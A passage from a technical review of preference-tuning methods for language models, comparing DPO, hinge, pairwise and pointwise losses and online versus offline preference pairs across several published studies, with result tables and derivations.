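$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

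The coefficient $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. DPO uses the same two gradients but multiplies them by a weight that shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair.

The most controlled test trained GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy across 22 runs with different settings. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score.

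On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. In a separate study, people preferred DPO's summaries to those from PPO's best setting 58% of the time, and the original SFT model's 43% of the time. If Preferred-FT was about as good as the SFT model, switching from Preferred-FT's loss to DPO's raised the human preference rate by roughly 15 points, though the study had only 122 comparisons for the SFT model and none for Preferred-FT.

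Rafailov and colleagues also found that replacing DPO's weight with a constant can make the model degenerate. With a constant weight, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after the policy ranks the pair correctly. Lowering the probability of bad responses therefore isn't enough to explain DPO's advantage, because training also has to limit how far it lowers them.

Tajwar and colleagues later found the same advantage for DPO over SFT on the chosen responses. But SFT trains on only half of the text that DPO uses, and in the summarization task the chosen responses came from a model much like the one being trained, so it could learn little from copying them.

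### Three losses crossed with three sources of pairs

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) crossed different losses with different sources of preference pairs. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model after SFT, and the tasks were Reddit summarization and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

They used the DPO loss and two versions of the hinge loss, which stops pushing on a pair once the chosen response leads by a set margin. The plain hinge loss, from an earlier method called SLiC, measures the lead in the policy's own log-probabilities:

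$$\max\big(0,\;1-\gamma\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big)$$

The relative hinge loss subtracts the reference policy's log-probability from each term, as DPO does. With or without this subtraction, at the setting used ($\gamma=0.05$), the hinge loss stops increasing the preferred response's lead once it reaches 20.

The pairs came from three sources:

- **Human pairs**: the original datasets, with responses from other models and labels from people.
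- **SFT samples**: pairs of responses from the SFT policy. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the human pairs, chose the winners.
- **Filtered samples**: the SFT policy wrote 64 responses per prompt and the researchers kept eight, accepting each with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. At $\beta=0.5$, a response one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. The survivors approximate samples from the ideal policy $\pi^*$, and the same reward model labelled the pairs.

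The SFT policy generated the responses before preference tuning began, so every run in the grid is offline. The table gives win rates in percent against the reference text in the SFT data. "Proxy" is the reward model that labelled the sampled pairs, "gold" is a second reward model trained on the same human data, and "judge" is the language model PaLM 2-L. RAFT and ReST ran for only one round.

| Loss | Source of pairs | Summaries: proxy | gold | judge | Dialogue: proxy | gold | judge |
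|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (RAFT) | Best sample | 74.84 | 68.51 | 53.77 | 58.21 | 40.00 | 24.99 |
| SFT (ReST) | Samples above a reward threshold | 49.03 | 46.17 | 34.36 | 43.48 | 30.33 | 15.58 |
| DPO | Human pairs | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 | 51.63 | 36.13 | 24.01 |
| DPO | SFT samples | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 | 85.09 | 58.65 | 39.56 |
| DPO | Filtered samples | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 59.15 | 40.98 |
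| Hinge | Human pairs | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 | 35.95 | 27.56 | 15.69 |
| Hinge | SFT samples | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 | 80.82 | 54.55 | 30.66 |
| Hinge | Filtered samples | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 | 82.21 | 55.22 | 32.56 |
| Relative hinge | Human pairs | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 | 49.55 | 37.23 | 22.89 |
| Relative hinge | SFT samples | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 | 82.40 | 56.55 | 35.96 |
| Relative hinge | Filtered samples | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 | 84.44 | 57.75 | 38.58 |

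On dialogue, changing the preference loss while keeping the same pairs moves the judge's win rate by 8 to 9 points, compared with 16 to 17 points for changing the pairs while keeping the same loss. On summaries, the two ranges overlap, at 2 to 7 points for changing the loss and 4 to 9 for changing the pairs.

Most of the spread across losses comes from the plain hinge loss. DPO and the relative hinge loss are never more than 3.6 points apart under the judge. The plain version has no reference policy to measure against, so it can push too hard on some pairs and ignore others. Suppose the SFT policy gives a long chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and a short rejected answer −80. The plain loss pushes until the chosen answer leads by 20, a shift of 60, while the relative loss stops after a shift of 20. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the plain loss would be zero and the model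 would not train on the pair.

The loss had a much larger effect in the supervised rows. RAFT and the DPO run on SFT samples used text from the same policy, and the same reward model picked the winners, but DPO's win rate was 15 points higher on both tasks. On dialogue, the choice between SFT and a loss that contrasts two responses therefore mattered about as much as the source of the pairs. The choice among sensible contrastive losses mattered little.

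The effect of where the pairs come from is harder to interpret, because switching from human pairs to sampled ones also changes the labeller and the prompts. Liu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best proxy win rate, which gives the runs on sampled pairs an advantage because the same proxy labelled those pairs. When human raters compared summaries from three DPO models, they chose the model trained on filtered samples 48% of the time, the one trained on human pairs 21%, and the one trained on SFT samples 10%. The automatic scores had ranked the last two in the opposite order.

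### Eight losses with separate tuning

Every cell in the grid above uses $\gamma=0.05$. Liu and colleagues had tested other values of $\gamma$ on the filtered summary pairs, so this setting may suit other cells less well. The main weakness of fixed-data comparisons is that if a researcher tunes a loss on one dataset and uses the same setting on another, the results may reflect the setting rather than the loss.

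Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the most to remove this problem. They trained eight losses on the same fixed pairs and, for most, tried at least six values of the scaling parameter $\beta$ and up to four learning rates. They then compared the best result from each loss.

The losses fall into two groups. A *pairwise* loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the gap between the scores of the two responses. A *pointwise* loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, regardless of the gap. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to the reference ones, and the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The preference pairs for the second column came from UltraFeedback.

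| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before preference tuning | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

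On a summarization test of 500 posts, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other, a difference that is probably noise. On ArenaHard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The same was true for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, but there was no clear winner with Llama 3.2 3B on the same data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste training on changes that don't improve the ranking. Suppose the policy scores the chosen response at 3 and the rejected one at 2. The order is already right, and a pairwise loss only widens the gap. A pointwise loss also pushes the rejected score below zero, which lowers the general level of scores for that prompt. They expect this to matter at intermediate difficulty, where the model has enough capacity to correct these levels but not enough to learn the hard pairs too. That would explain why the two kinds of loss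 perform differently in some setups and not in others, but there is no measure of difficulty that could have predicted which. They also limit the claim to fixed data, since an online run might behave differently.

All eight losses push rejected responses down, so comparing them can't show whether this helps. A better comparison in the same study used only UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT on the chosen responses, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.7%. Running DPO on the same pairs from that model raised it to 23.4%. The preference part of the ORPO loss did about as well, at 24.1%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added an SFT term to that loss, pushing the chosen responses up more, the win rate fell to 13.4%.

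### How much tuning and distance matter

Tuning $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss in some setups. On summaries, tuning raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0, compared with the fixed value of 1 implied by the original versions of both losses. The best and worst tuned losses on that task differ by only 5.4 points. An experiment that leaves one loss at its default $\beta$ could therefore easily show a large difference between losses that almost disappears with tuning.

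The best $\beta$ also changes with the data. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 0.001 on summaries to 0.2 on UltraFeedback for ASFT, but fell from 0.05 to 0.01 for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$ and note that their summary results may understate what DPO can do.

Even well-tuned losses can leave the policy at very different distances from the reference policy after one pass over the same pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting for DPO was $\beta=0.003$. DPO's weight on a pair starts at 0.5, and at this setting it would still be about 0.43 after the relative log-probability gap had grown to 100. The weight therefore shrinks too slowly to limit DPO's updates as intended. The learning rate and the length of training probably determine how far the policy moves.

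Tang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing runs at equal KL. Rafailov and colleagues did the same with fixed pairs on the film-review task, where DPO still outperformed the simpler losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot win rate against KL for Llama 3.1 8B. Pairwise losses reach higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that DPO outperforms SFT on chosen responses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the contrastive losses.

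### Chosen responses better than the model's own

Training with SFT on the chosen responses doesn't always give poor results. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model based on Llama 3.1. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They used the best response as the chosen one and varied everything else. These are their UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. MMLU measures knowledge, IFEval instruction-following, TruthfulQA truthfulness and GSM8K school mathematics.

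| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best against second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best against the policy's fresh samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

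On AlpacaEval 2, SFT gets nearly all of DPO's gain. DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones beats SFT by 3 to 5 points on knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness, so the rejected responses still help. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, SFT reached 18.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO reached 20.9%.

The last row tests a theorem. Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, the DPO gradient is, for small $\beta$, approximately

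$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses. That is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak KL penalty. The downward push nearly cancels because the average gradient of log-probability over a policy's own samples is zero. The results of the two methods are almost identical, as predicted.

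A negative gradient on a model's fresh samples doesn't necessarily teach it anything. Online DPO normally ranks several fresh responses and lowers the probability of the worst, so the gradient carries information about which responses are bad. If the response is picked at random instead, the gradient reflects only what the model already tends to write.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO. When they raised that quality and kept the gap between chosen and rejected responses about the same, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7 to 9 points. When they kept the chosen responses and widened the gap by replacing the rejected ones, the win rate rose by about 1 point. Both results come from pairs in which the chosen responses were mostly good enough to copy.

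### Chosen responses worse than the model's own

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used preference data with responses too weak to be worth imitating. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model with a chat rating near or above that of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained two Llama models on the rest, once with SFT on the chosen responses and once with DPO on the pairs. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen responses itself and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. They averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

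| Model and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In the first two rows, weaker models wrote both responses in each pair, so neither the model's own samples nor better text can explain the gains. SFT pulled the model toward the weaker text, while DPO learned from the difference between the two responses. DPO gained only 0.6 and 1.2 points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT lowering the score. Reversing the preferences in the third experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so DPO's gains depend on the preference labels.

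Geng and colleagues used an artificial test to show how DPO can improve on both responses in its training pairs. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before tuning, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairing three-heading answers with each other left it at 6.1.

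A formula from Pan and colleagues accounts for this pattern. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula depends on the ratio of the chosen and rejected distributions, not on how good either one is. Suppose heading counts are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 3 for chosen answers and 2 for rejected ones. The log of the ratio is then $k-2.5$ for an answer with $k$ headings, so it keeps growing even above the chosen average of 3. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability by $e^{10k}$, up to a constant. If the reference policy's count is also normal, with mean 5.9 and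 variance 1, the ideal policy averages 15.9 headings. If the chosen and rejected distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 and the policy doesn't change.

Pan and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO shouldn't be expected to write much better responses than the chosen ones. In their special case, where $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula returns exactly $\pi_w$. With a smaller $\beta$, the resulting policy can go well beyond the chosen responses in whatever direction the pairs point, which isn't always an improvement, as the 81 headings show.

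Geng and colleagues also prove a version for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its strength is its cosine similarity to the true direction. The student has strength $\alpha_0$, and the teachers that label the chosen and rejected examples have strengths $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. The useful part of this movement has size $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$, and the student improves if this exceeds a noise term from the teachers' errors. With $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.3$, the useful part is 0.072, although both teachers are much weaker than the student. With $\alpha_0=0.95$ it falls to about 0.02, so the same pairs help a stronger student less.

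The effect also appeared in a full training recipe. The developers of Tülu 3 trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on pairs from strong models, judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the model and prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, with no judge. The starting model averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks, and DPO raised the average to 63.0 with the original pairs and 63.4 with the weak pairs. SFT helped only on responses from models stronger than the starting model, and even SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen raised the average less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

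This seems to conflict with the claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, since both teams started from the same model. But Geng and colleagues found that chosen quality does matter up to a point. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B gained only 2.1 points, and raising chosen quality past the starting model's own level added little. They average over many benchmarks, whereas Pan and colleagues found a large quality effect mainly on AlpacaEval 2. The weak Qwen pairs show a similar effect on that benchmark, where 3B over 1.5B scored 36.1% and 1.5B over 0.5B scored only 15.8%.

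These experiments show that a contrastive loss can improve a model without using the model's own current samples, and that SFT on the same chosen responses often can't. The size of the effect depends on how the chosen responses compare with the model's own. SFT comes close to DPO when they are much better, and hurts the model when they are worse. All the starting models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of these studies tests a stronger model.

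DPO can also make a model worse, as it did when Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from the 72B Qwen model paired with responses from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both responses in a pair fell during training. Both were far better than what Tülu could write, so lowering their probabilities probably removed good behaviour.

Adding the model's own responses to fixed preference pairs can also improve results. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected responses came from the model, while keeping the quality of the chosen responses the same. With 10% of these pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing all the second-best rejected responses with the worst available had changed the win rate by only 2.9 points. When the chosen responses were low-quality, adding the model's own responses raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

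## Direct preference methods trained on fresh samples

Pan and colleagues improved DPO by mixing in pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself, and these pairs needed to make up only a tenth of the data. In online DPO, the current policy writes both responses in every pair, and the loss stays the same. Comparing it with ordinary DPO should therefore show how much fresh samples help, as long as nothing else changes. Something else often does change, usually the judge that decides which response is better.

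### The online loop

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop in five steps:

1. The current policy writes $K$ responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one.
4. The run takes a DPO step on these pairs.
5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

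With two responses per prompt, the judge only has to choose the better one. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. For such tasks, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skipped a prompt for that step if its responses were all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half of the mathematics prompts from each batch.

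The policy's weights affect the online loss through both the probabilities it assigns to responses and the responses it generates. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, ignore the second effect when computing the gradient and treat each new pair as if it came from a fixed dataset. A full gradient would also push the policy to generate pairs that are easy to rank, for example by making its bad answers worse.

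To save time, many runs don't refresh their samples at every update. Lanchantin and colleagues write $s$ for the number of updates between refreshes. A run with $s=1$ is fully online, a run with $s=\infty$ is offline, and they call anything in between *semi-online*. *Iterative* DPO usually refreshes once per pass over all the prompts, so $s$ is very large.

The judge can be a reward model, a program, a larger language model or the policy itself. DPO training gives a model an implicit reward for any response, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* uses that reward to build the preference pairs for the next round of DPO.

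Finally, the reference policy can stay fixed or be updated during training. Guo and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference in their online mathematics runs and kept it fixed in their chat runs. Updating the reference can add a separate gain, because it weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model.

### An early test with a much stronger judge

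Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of a 2023 Google model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Their offline runs used existing response pairs that people had labeled with their preferences. In the online runs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one. The researchers ran PaLM 2-L on each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores so that position would not affect the choice.

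Human raters then compared the finished models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each side won and the average quality score out of 5.

| Task and loss | Online won | Tie | Offline won | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
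| Summaries, IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, relative hinge | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The online DPO model also wrote longer answers, which raters tend to favour, but it still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply at around step 3,500 as it overfitted the fixed pairs, while the online run kept improving and moved ahead after about step 4,000.

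Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO depended heavily on the judge that labelled its training pairs. On summaries evaluated by Gemini Pro, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when the judge was PaLM 2-L, 47% when it was the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36% when it was PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. All three runs used the same loss and the same kind of fresh samples. In another run, Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with a reward model trained on AI feedback, and that version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the PaLM 2-L version.

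The judge's instructions also affect the results. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge, PaLM 2-L, to prefer very short answers on the helpfulness task, the average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26.

So part of the online advantage in the table probably comes from PaLM 2-L's labels. Running offline DPO on the old pairs with new labels from PaLM 2-L would separate that part from the effect of fresh samples, but the main comparisons don't include such a run. Fresh samples did not make up for a weak judge on summaries, but on helpfulness, online DPO beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons even with a weak judge, PaLM 2-XS, labelling pairs for the larger PaLM 2-S.

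Later studies by Lanchantin and colleagues, and by Liu and colleagues in the Humanline experiments, used one judge for both kinds of pair. Tang and colleagues had already given their offline runs better labels than the online ones, and online IPO still performed better.

### Fresh pairs help some models and hurt others

Sun and colleagues also used a single judge and found that fresh pairs aren't always better. They took their fixed pairs from UltraFeedback and replaced the GPT-4 labels with labels from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter judge model. For the fresh pairs, they sampled two responses from the policy to each of the same prompts and labelled them with PairRM too.

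Sun and colleagues ran two rounds, using either fixed or fresh pairs in each, and tested all four combinations. Each round was one pass over about 61,000 pairs and used its starting model as the new reference policy. The policy generated fresh pairs only at the start of a round, so this is iterative DPO, and the last pairs in a round are much older than in a strictly online run. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

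| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 | 5.41 | 1.81 |
| Fixed pairs | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 1.28 |
| Fresh pairs | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 | 4.85 | 1.02 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 | 9.27 | 2.51 |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 | 7.65 | 2.01 |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 | 7.08 | 2.79 |
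| Fresh, then fresh | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 2.21 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned, did better with fresh pairs than with fixed ones at every point. The Zephyr run started from a Mistral-7B model that had been through SFT only. In the first round, it gained more than twice as much from fixed pairs as from fresh ones. After a round on fixed pairs, fresh pairs raised its score by 12.5 points, while more fixed pairs raised it by 3.0. The three weaker models always did better with fixed pairs.

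The results for the weaker models are much less certain than those for Llama-3 and Zephyr. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points. Fresh pairs lowered Phi-2's score by 1.6 points in the first round, which could be partly noise, and several of the other gaps are below 1 point.

The fixed and fresh pairs here also come from different models. UltraFeedback contains answers from models much stronger than Phi-2, so its fixed pairs can include responses Phi-2 would rarely write. Llama-3, by contrast, can often write better answers than the fixed set contains. The comparison therefore tests whether a model should start from its own text or other models' text more than it tests how often a model should refresh its own text.

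The original UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Replacing those labels with labels from PairRM makes the comparison fair, but it may also have made the fixed pairs weaker than the ones a developer would really use.

### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In *preference injection*, the model has not yet learned the judge's preferences and rarely writes answers that match them, so it needs diverse pairs. In *preference fine-tuning*, it can already write answers that the judge prefers, and high-quality pairs help more. Llama-3 is in the second stage from the start, Zephyr enters it after a round of training on fixed pairs, and the weaker models stay in the first.

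On its own, this only restates the table, because Sun and colleagues assign the stages by checking which pairs worked better. To make a prediction, they compute a *boundary score* before training. For each prompt, PairRM compares both fresh responses with both fixed ones, and the score is the share of these comparisons that the fresh responses win. A score above 0.5 means the next round should use fresh pairs. (One caption reverses the formula, but the algorithm and reported scores fit this version.) Computing the score on 2,000 prompts takes about 3% as much computation as one pass over the training data.

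The theory behind the score starts from an ideal text distribution $\pi_G$, in which the gap between two responses' log-probabilities equals the gap in the judge's reward, so $\pi_G\propto e^{r}$. Sun and colleagues then ask whether the current policy or the source of the fixed pairs ranks responses more like $\pi_G$. To simplify, they assume that the policy always gives its own responses a higher probability than the fixed ones, which held in 84% to 97% of the comparisons they checked. Under this assumption, the question becomes which set of responses the judge prefers.

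The score predicts well. It was 0.62 for Llama-3 at the start and 0.23 for Phi-2. For Zephyr it rose from 0.40 at the start to 0.66 after a round on fixed pairs, which matches the switch. Across tests of DPO on five models and SLiC on three of them, Sun and colleagues report 24 cases where the score could be used to choose between fixed and fresh pairs, and it gave the better choice in 22. Always choosing fixed pairs would have been right in 16. All eight cases where fresh pairs did better came from Llama-3 and Zephyr.

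In the first failure, Zephyr scored 0.58 after a DPO round on fresh pairs, but fixed pairs then took its win rate to 22.22% and fresh pairs only to 19.16%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the fresh responses, which a GPT-4 judge preferred to the fixed ones only 46% of the time. PairRM, the training judge, disagreed with GPT-4, the final judge, about which responses were better, so the rule can fail when the two judges' preferences differ. In the second failure, which involved SLiC, Llama-3 scored 0.66 after a round on fixed pairs, but fresh pairs then cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the SLiC and DPO losses may be responsible.

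The score measures only which responses the judge prefers, but according to the account, diversity matters in the first stage. To test diversity separately, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third set of pairs for Zephyr. GPT-4 preferred these responses to the chosen ones in the fixed set about 59% of the time. But the pairs had little diversity, which Sun and colleagues define as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the model. The gains below are in points of length-adjusted win rate.

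| Pairs | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Written by Llama-3 | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Fresh, written by Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the first round, Llama-3's better responses were no more useful than Zephyr's own, and both sets did much worse than the fixed pairs, so always picking the better responses would have failed. This supports the diversity part of the account and fits Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO learns from the difference between two responses even when both are weak. In the second round, Llama-3's better responses helped more than the fixed pairs, as the account predicts.

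Zephyr's own responses helped even more in the second round, by about 4 points. The account doesn't cover a benefit from a model's own text beyond the text's quality. But this extra benefit is doubtful, because without the length adjustment the two models' win rates were almost the same, at 36.85% with Zephyr's own pairs and 37.03% with Llama-3's.

The two-stage account is a useful rule of thumb, and there is some evidence for its mechanism, but only from one model. Coverage theory also predicts that resampling works only once a model writes good responses often enough for training to find and amplify them, and a round of training on fixed pairs could have brought Zephyr to that point. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

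### Refreshing the model's own samples

Lanchantin and colleagues come much closer to isolating the effect of refreshing the samples, because even their offline run used text from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored by the same judge as in the online runs. For mathematics, the judge was a program that checks final answers. For chat, it was the open reward model Athene-RM-8B, and the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics tests, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (with the AI judge in brackets), and scores on ArenaHard.

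| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | ArenaHard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, $s=\infty$ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
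| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

In each column, offline DPO produced roughly half of online DPO's gain over the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 judge, for instance, the offline run added 25.9 points and the online run another 29.9. For an already tuned model, refreshing the samples therefore seems to matter about as much as the first round of DPO on the model's own text.

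The chat runs give cleaner evidence because the reference policy stayed fixed in all the DPO runs. But they used only 1,000 prompts, so 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each went through them about 48 times. If the offline run reused saved responses, it trained on the same pairs in every pass, while the online run trained on new text. Part of the gap would then come from having more text rather than fresher text. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best reward on separate prompts, which limits the effect of overfitting but doesn't remove this difference in the amount of text.

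On mathematics, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference policy each time they refreshed the samples, partly for stability, while the offline run kept it fixed. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so online training with a fixed reference could push the model toward extremely short answers and lower its reward. A fixed reference doesn't prevent this because DPO training never measures the KL penalty.

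Fresh samples also help only with what the judge rewards. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics prompts alone.

### Why online DPO and GRPO tie on mathematics

Online DPO and GRPO look like very different losses, but in these mathematics runs they are nearly the same update. With $s=1$ and a reference that moves at every refresh, the policy equals the reference whenever a new pair arrives. As at the first step of the original DPO recipe, every pair then gets a weight of $\frac12$, and the update is

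$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

GRPO gives each response its reward minus the group average. Suppose $k$ of $n$ responses are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. Each correct response then gets a weight of $1-k/n$ and each incorrect one a weight of $-k/n$. Adding them up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_i-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\big(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

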